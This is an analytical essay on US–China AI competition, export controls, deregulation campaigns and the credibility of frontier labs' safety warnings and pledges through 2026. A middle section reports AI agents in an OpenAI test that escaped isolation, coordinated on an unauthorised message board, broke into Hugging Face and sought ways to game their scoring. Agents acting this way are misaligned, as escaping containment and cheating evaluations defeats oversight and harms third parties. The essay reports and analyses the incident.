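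| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Unprecedented risks, mostly in general terms | Shared: an international public good | None by name | None |
| China's AI+ Initiative, August 2025 | Opaque models, errors, discrimination | National: growth through wide adoption | None | Adoption targets for officials |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Insecure or untrustworthy AI | Shared: wider access and development | None | None |
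| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | A need for better rules on AI | National: growth, and perhaps general AI | None by name, but stresses self-reliance | Priorities for government bodies |

All seven texts mention some danger. They differ much more over who gets the prize. China's government used its most generous language in the document meant for foreigners. That language may be sincere, but a country that trails in computing power also has an obvious reason to say that everyone should share the benefits.

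None of these texts limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The strongest binding rules so far are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, well before the famous warnings about extinction, but legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

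### How the race with China entered US policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer describes the American response in an article based on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Defence contractors and technology companies noticed the plan quickly. The same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

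Other executives also cited China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. Their interest in the money gave them a reason to exaggerate the threat from China, though the threat may still be real.

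In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed policies to address this worry. It called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. It also recommended that the United States promise to let only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press China and Russia to make the same promise.

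The government acted on both kinds of advice, but faster on the competitive kind. It imposed broad export controls in October 2022, 19 months after the report. It took until November 2024 for Presidents Biden and Xi to agree to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since a government can restrict its exports alone but needs a partner for an agreement.

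Transformer is not a neutral source on this history, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. But the same foundation funded CSET and RAND, which the article names among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. This part of the criticism is more credible because it is aimed partly at the publication's own backers.

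### Decisive advantage and the chip controls

In October 2022, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support, and it tightened these controls in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the first round as a decisive shift from targeting particular companies to targeting the computing power behind frontier AI.

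Export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them look worthwhile to people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage. If whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else for good, delaying a rival by even a few months could settle the contest, and avoiding defeat matters far more than lost sales. The controls are a practical way to cause that delay because developers train the strongest models on huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a handful of companies, in the United States and allied countries, can make the chips or the machines. For someone who thinks AI will spread gradually like electricity, a few months are worth much less, and the lost sales and Chinese retaliation matter more.

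Some evidence suggests that people who thought this way designed the controls. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the commission. According to the Cairo Review, the policy discussion shifted in 2021 and 2022 from a broad concern about misuse of advanced AI to a concern that China might misuse AI or gain unspecified advantages by reaching AGI first.

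This looks like the attention hazard that Bostrom described, in which experts on a danger help to convince a government of a weapon's value, but the timing complicates that reading. According to Transformer, ideas about imminent AGI and decisive advantage became widely popular after the release of ChatGPT, which came out a month after the first controls. The government's public reasons for the controls were more ordinary: China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. National security adviser Jake Sullivan had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips, but an official could want such a lead without expecting superintelligence.

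Belief in AGI therefore probably influenced some of the people who wrote the first controls, and better explains why the government kept tightening them. Amadori and colleagues quote a January 2025 Axios article that describes Biden's senior officials as "unusually blunt in private" about beating China. The officials had also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the journalists had the impression that beating China was all that mattered. Their private remarks are better evidence of their motives than a speech would be, although officials who brief journalists still have an audience in mind.

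The controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain without stopping it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. It also learned to use computing power more efficiently. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which tougher American measures push China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially in the Taiwan Strait. If that is right, the controls may make it harder for the two governments to reach the safety agreement that an American lead is supposed to make possible.

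#### What changed under Trump

The Trump administration kept talking about a race with China but changed its idea of the prize. Several officials doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so selling chips abroad could help America win. The chipmaker Nvidia called export controls misguided for much the same reason. Rendall and colleagues recount that by October 2026 the government had repeatedly loosened the controls and allowed Nvidia to send its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

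The United States faced the same rival under both presidents. Officials who saw AI as a race with a decisive winner withheld chips from that rival, while those who saw AI as a market were more willing to sell them. This is some of the best evidence that belief in a winner-take-all prize affects policy, although Nvidia's lobbying and the new president's preferences could have led to much the same result.

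### The race as an argument against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

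Newsom instead objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The following year he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The campaign may have helped make the veto politically easier, but there is little sign that fear of China decided it.

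In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements with a similar theme, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it despite these warnings.

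Gilad Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such campaigns that a country should give up safety rules to gain speed, then write rules later from a position of strength. If the United States and China both do this out of fear of each other, both end up with dangerous technology that nobody supervises. Abiri calls this outcome "mutually assured deregulation."

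His criticism is unusual because he judges the idea by its own standard, national security, instead of asking people to care less about winning. He argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation, and moving faster makes a country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

- On the lead, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
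- On innovation, he argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about liability discourages investment.
- On security, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier soon, biological weapons easier later, and uncontrollable AGI more likely in the end.

The point about security is the strongest, because rules against helping people make pathogens protect a country whatever its rival does. The evidence on innovation is thinner, because much of the research he cites is about environmental rules. One review found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage innovation in cleaner technologies, but AI rules may work differently. The shrinking gap is a good reason not to expect an ordinary lead to last, but someone who believes in an intelligence explosion could reply that even a two-month lead might become permanent.

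The claim that deregulation is mutual also requires evidence from China, and that evidence is mixed. In 2023 the Chinese government softened its draft rules on generative AI, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. It kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that China's internal debates are opaque, so its motives are harder to establish than American ones. The rules that survived were also largely about political control, and a government can strictly regulate what chatbots say while doing little to prevent loss of control over AI.

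Companies' 2025 submissions to the White House show that competitive language can accompany requests for safety measures. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and objected to burdensome state rules. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to develop a robust ability to test powerful systems for national security risks. An official who read both could conclude that competing with China requires testing, but that the testing shouldn't slow companies down much.

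Military AI raises a similar problem. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers use the supposed arms race and talk of existential risk together to get AI into defence systems without meeting the usual safety standards. They contrast this with the Cold War, when Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found the study of how much risk people will accept from a technology. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought society, not engineers, should decide how much risk was acceptable.

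The comparison is useful because Starr developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Americans kept safety standards for nuclear power despite that rivalry, so rivalry need not force them to abandon standards for AI. But this example concerns power stations, and the superpowers took frightening risks with nuclear weapons.

### Leading as a safety measure

Many officials who want to win the AI race say they want to do so for the sake of safety. In spring 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Joe Biden made a gentler version of this argument in his farewell address, saying AI needed safeguards and that America, not China, must lead its development.

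This is a serious argument. American legislators cannot regulate Chinese companies, so if the best systems came from China, even an American government very worried about AI could do little to make them safer. A country can also spread its standards by selling products that are used around the world. And anyone who fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence has a reason to prefer an imperfect American developer.

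The argument also requires the leader to have a standard to spread. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by September 2026, and an order Trump signed that June let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports one exception, also in June, when the government banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The government had to use export control law because no law dealt specifically with AI safety.

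Both sides can learn from the episode. The government could stop the models only because an American company had built them, which supports Bessent's argument. But it had to use a law meant to keep technology away from foreigners, because Congress had given it nothing better. That September, Trump rejected a call from AI companies to slow down, and later that month some of them signed voluntary commitments with him instead.

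### What China's leaders and companies want

American officials would have more reason to hurry if China's government were trying to build superintelligence first, but it is unclear from its public statements whether it is. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology, urged the country to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in the state newspaper *People's Daily* that AI was a commanding height in the competition between major powers.

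These ambitious words describe a real competition, but leading an important industry is very different from racing to build a superintelligence that would disarm every rival. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI can simply mean "general-purpose AI", so a promise to develop it may sound grander in English translation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks China's leaders see AI mainly as a tool for achieving their economic, political and social goals.

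The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards artificial superintelligence. But Chinese companies have had much less to spend than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks AGI would need a body to interact with the physical world.

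The steps the Chinese government has not taken may be more informative. A crash programme for AGI would probably need to concentrate the country's scarce advanced chips, and Transformer finds no concerted government attempt to do so. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. But the authorities have advised AI leaders not to travel to the United States, and the state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI. Both steps are consistent with a race, but also with ordinary industrial policy and suspicion of Washington.

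Supporters of export controls can interpret China's modest aims as a sign that the controls are working. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. A country might concentrate on everyday uses of AI because it believes in them, or because a rival has blocked the alternative. In the second case, China could begin racing as soon as it had enough chips, so its restraint wouldn't prove that the race narrative was false.

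Talk of a race makes it harder for people to advocate cooperation, whatever China's leaders intend. One participant at the Shanghai meeting said that the Action Plan had weakened Chinese advocates of guardrails. In the United States, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on international AI rules with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Both cases suggest how the race narrative could prevent an agreement, though neither shows that a particular agreement failed because of it.

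### The US–China talks of 2026

Despite all this, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two countries had agreed to discuss machines that surpass humans.

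Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of the result differed. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but offered no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke compares these versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

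The accounts are compatible, and leaders sometimes agree on a principle before their officials write it down. But with an unwritten agreement, neither side has much to check. Keeping humans involved in military decisions is also narrower than keeping AI under human control, since a general could approve every strike while a laboratory lost control of a system it was training.

According to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported in the spring that the two countries were considering official discussions about AI, with Bessent leading the American side. The AI incidents of July, when models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, therefore can't have started the process. They are a good explanation for the incident channel, though, because each government now has a concrete reason to fear that it might mistake an escaped AI for an enemy attack.

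Rivalry could also explain the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on preventing naval incidents in 1972, and they kept competing. Governments want such arrangements because they are rivals whose forces might misread each other. An incident channel would be useful even if neither government took the risk of extinction seriously. Trump apparently didn't, since he dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax in the same month.

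The leaders do seem to have found common ground in the shared danger, though. Both sides' accounts emphasise guardrails or human control, and neither describes a division of AI's benefits. That fits poorly with the view that a bargain needs both halves of the message. However, neither side needs compensation for opening a communication channel, because it gives up so little by doing so. One side might demand a share of the benefits in return for limits on frontier AI, but the talks haven't produced any such limits.

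### Framing, progress and politics changed together

It is hard to tell whether governments changed course because of how people described AI, since so much else changed at the same time. On 20 January 2025, Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, DeepSeek released R1, a model whose ability surprised many Americans. Sacks cited R1 as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right. The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump took office. If American officials had lost interest in catastrophe by then, the cause could have been the race narrative, a Chinese technical success, or an election decided mainly by other issues.

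People can also invoke the race with China to get a policy they already want. Samm Sacks, who reported the remark from Shanghai, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right that this happens often, the number of speeches about China would rise along with the policies, even if the speeches persuaded nobody.

Comparing two points in the same presidency is more useful because fewer things change. Between July 2025 and September 2026, Trump kept saying that America had to win, yet his administration moved from a plan for dominance to a dialogue with China. More capable AI and the incidents of July could explain the shift, as could Trump's wish for better relations with Xi, which also affected trade. The race narrative did not prevent the talks, but without it the two governments might have started earlier or agreed to more.

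## Whether warnings from companies in the race are believed and acted on

Frontier labs usually see what their strongest models can do months before anyone else, so they are often the first to learn about a new danger. They also hope to earn enormous sums from these models. A government that wants to know how dangerous AI is therefore has to rely partly on companies that are very well informed but far from neutral.

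A sceptical official can explain a lab's warning in three ways. The lab may mean it. The lab may be advertising, since a product powerful enough to threaten humanity should also be useful to businesses. Or the lab may want rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks accused Anthropic of it in October 2025.

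A company can warn about AI both because it is worried and because the warning helps its business. An executive who fears AI may still notice that the fear impresses investors, and a rule that protects the public may also keep newcomers out of the market. A warning isn't false just because the company would profit from it, but the profit motive makes the warning weak evidence on its own, so listeners should look at what the company does next.

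### What makes a signal costly

Costly signals are better evidence of a company's sincerity than warnings because insincere companies are less likely to send them. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere about AI's dangers. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would publish a warning, then a warning should raise the legislator's estimate to only 60%. If the company instead delays a profitable model, which 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of insincere ones would do, the estimate should rise to 89%.

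A large expense is weak evidence that a company's warnings are sincere if an insincere company would spend as much. In June 2026, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and described them as first steps "to signal our seriousness". The money is good evidence that Anthropic wants those laws, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals would want them too and might spend just as much.

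Stock-market documents have a similar weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus in which the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus presents AI as both a prize and a danger, but companies list risks largely to protect themselves from shareholders who might later sue. A company that privately dismissed the risk of extinction could have included the same warning on its lawyers' advice.

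### Pledges before the July break-in

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

This looks like strong evidence that the prize mattered more to Anthropic than the danger, and critics have used it that way. A more charitable interpretation is that Anthropic was being honest. A promise to pause requires nothing until it applies, so an insincere company could have left it in place and quietly broken it later. Game theory also gives the decision some support, because stopping alone does little good if rivals are certain to continue. But the same reasoning would justify any lab in refusing any sacrifice. It also implies that Anthropic's earlier promise was never as reassuring as it sounded.

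Two months later, Anthropic did hold back a valuable product. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking computer systems, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. The public evidence partly supports Anthropic's warning about the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of that evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

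Restricting Mythos Preview was the closest Anthropic came to a costly signal in the first half of the year. But the restriction also brought the company a great deal of publicity, and it didn't last long. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

In June Anthropic also published a post about having the option to slow or pause AI development, which is much weaker than a promise to do so. Amodei's essay that month was more specific, proposing that the government treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block any model that failed.

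The proposal is probably not just a bid to burden competitors. The threshold would exempt small companies, so most of the cost would fall on Anthropic and a few equally rich rivals, although a newcomer that grew past the threshold would find the tests harder to afford than they would. A company concerned only with its own profits would also probably not have asked for the Trump administration to have the power to block its products. The administration disliked Anthropic and briefly banned two of its models that same month. Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism, but the power could still hurt the company badly.

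Outside evaluation had begun before any of these proposals. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. So labs that compete fiercely were already willing to accept some checks, at least as a pilot.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

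OpenAI said its system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information it could use to cheat. METR's account differs slightly, as it thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) notes that some researchers dislike calling the system "rogue" because it was pursuing a goal people had set.

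The agents did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but the incident gave people outside the labs a new kind of evidence. Until then, warnings about loss of control had rested mainly on theory, laboratory experiments and the word of people in the industry. This time, another company was the victim, and an independent organisation examined what happened. People could believe that OpenAI's agents had escaped without trusting OpenAI's motives, especially since the news was so embarrassing for OpenAI.

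Safety warnings from OpenAI's own staff seem to have had less effect. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that executives had dismissed them months before the models began hacking outside systems. The staff were not trying to sell the executives anything or get a competitor regulated. If the report is right, executives can ignore a warning even when they have little reason to doubt the person giving it, because acting on it would be expensive.

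### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He opened with the prize, predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and recalled that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had begun to accelerate its own development around the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might attempt.

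Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet. A forecast with a date is more informative than a general warning because it puts the speaker's reputation at some risk. The difference is slight, because if no swarm takes over, he can say that the safeguards worked or that the capability existed but nobody misused it.

The plan had three steps:

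- Frontier labs would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, including to the process of training a model.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Anthropic's only unilateral commitment concerned the evaluators. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. This makes the plan easier to accept, but it also makes support for the plan weaker evidence of sincerity, since a company loses no ground if its rivals slow down too. The unilateral commitment is a better test of whether Anthropic meant what it said.

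Two former employees had arguably given up more to make their warnings, since leaving a frontier lab shortly before it sells shares to the public is expensive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier because he thought neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly. Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". Sacks nevertheless suspected that Coxon's resignation had been staged.

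#### What Altman and Musk agreed to

The leading labs' commitments were much narrower than the agreement to slow down that headlines suggested in September. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also welcomed federal safety standards and said his company need not wait for legislation. Musk replied "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything.

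Altman and Musk had their own reasons to agree. OpenAI had just been responsible for the industry's worst incident so far, and outside evaluators could help it regain trust. A company that is behind also gains time to catch up if the leaders slow down. Their support may still be sincere, but these motives make it hard for an observer to tell.

The slowdown could also benefit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for pacing it. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Limiting the rate of progress would tend to keep Anthropic in the lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

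This criticism is better than the usual charge of regulatory capture because it doesn't depend on guessing Amodei's motives. It also leads to a practical conclusion, that someone other than the companies should limit how fast AI is developed. Amodei wants governments involved too, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the companies until a law exists.

### Trump's reply and the White House Accord

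President Trump rejected the call to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he argued, and the case for his position included the claim that winning would help address the risks. His response is a clear example of a listener accepting the companies' message that AI is a prize while disregarding their warning about its dangers. The companies had helped prompt this response by telling Washington for years that AI would decide the balance of power, and Amodei's own essay still described the American lead as something to protect.

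Yet on 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump signed a safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

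The signatories understood the accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future laws, so Amodei can still hope for them. But at the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

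The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

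A company could meet every one of these deadlines without learning whether its models are safe. Stan observes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor is also a weaker promise than giving evaluators the same access as an employee, because an auditor who sees only what the company selects can easily miss the problem. Still, the deadlines will let journalists and competitors point out a failure, such as one of the six companies having no auditor in January.

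### Warnings in court

Six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

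Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and slower improvement is one way of offering less. Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman's view that safety work can start without a waiver is right for anything a company can do alone, such as hiring evaluators, but a shared limit on pace would require rivals to agree. In November, most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

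Other plaintiffs complained that the companies hadn't slowed down. On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued the leading labs in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

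The companies thus faced one lawsuit because their leaders had seemed to agree on slowing down, and another because they had described a grave danger and carried on. Both suits make it riskier for executives to speak. If courts take the suits seriously, a warning will carry somewhat more legal risk, and an executive who issues one anyway will deserve more belief. But many executives would stop talking. The public would then lose early information from the only people who have it, and the companies that had never warned anyone would be in the safest legal position.

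### What the companies have delivered

By early December, the companies had acted mostly on the parts of Amodei's plan that cost them least:

| Part of the September plan | In place by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | METR inside Anthropic; promises from six companies to hire an auditor | A date for the auditors to finish |
| Limits on pace among companies in democracies | Anthropic's own 14-day wait | A limit that binds more than one company |
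| Agreements with authoritarian governments | A US–China dialogue and incident channel | Any limit on frontier AI |

#### Evaluators

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and that Anthropic was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether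 it considers a removal justified.

An insincere company would find it harder to give six well-informed outsiders office badges than to publish an essay, because the outsiders could discover something that damages a share sale worth many billions of dollars.

A company can withhold much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major publication from METR's work at Anthropic, appeared under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could freely give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold anything that "could accelerate other AI developers".

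That explanation is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would hardly slow the race. But a company that cared only about its lead would also want to withhold the details. In the pilot earlier in the year, METR said it had left out no further information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted the omission. The comparison is rough because the topics were different, but it suggests that evaluators will have the most trouble showing their evidence on the subject that worries Amodei most. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the withheld evidence themselves.

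#### The 14-day wait

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. Anthropic would start following some of them voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

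Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought the new pledge was. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After the pledge, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

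The arithmetic supports Häggström. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With a 14-day wait for each model, Anthropic would have to train 26 frontier models to gain one year. If only six more generations separate today's models from very dangerous ones, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 12 weeks. This overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can use the previous model during each wait.

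Amodei presented the wait as a small experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said it could grow. Its main value may be in testing whether evaluators inside Anthropic can verify that the company observes the rule. If they can, it would be easier to write a longer wait into law and apply it to everyone. A six-month pledge that nobody could verify might be worth less.

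#### Delays and releases

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This may be the biggest sacrifice any lab made after the September call, because a leader that delays training gives its rivals a chance to pass it. How much Anthropic gave up depends on how long the delay lasts and whether it would have needed the time anyway, since companies often postpone products for technical reasons.

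OpenAI instead postponed going public, which Altman said it would not do until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Staying private might protect OpenAI from shareholders who want quick profits, but it doesn't slow model development, and the company was in no danger of running out of money.

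Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after their chief executives had agreed that AI was moving too fast. Neither company had promised to stop, but the launches show how far the call to slow down was from an actual slowdown.

That month more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, as well as the 2023 extinction warning that Amodei signed. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's February decision on pauses.

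Amodei answers that being in front lets Anthropic pull the industry towards safer habits, a process he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to copy the embedded evaluators fits this account. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is another promise to pause, but one where Anthropic would judge when it applied.

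### Did the warnings open the way to coordination?

The hopeful account of 2026 is that the double message worked. Amodei described a danger that threatened everyone and a prize that would survive a slower pace. His fiercest rivals publicly agreed with him, and within three weeks six companies had signed a common set of safety commitments. By December those commitments had dates. Companies that normally refuse to share anything had accepted checks, one of the outcomes that would count as helping coordination.

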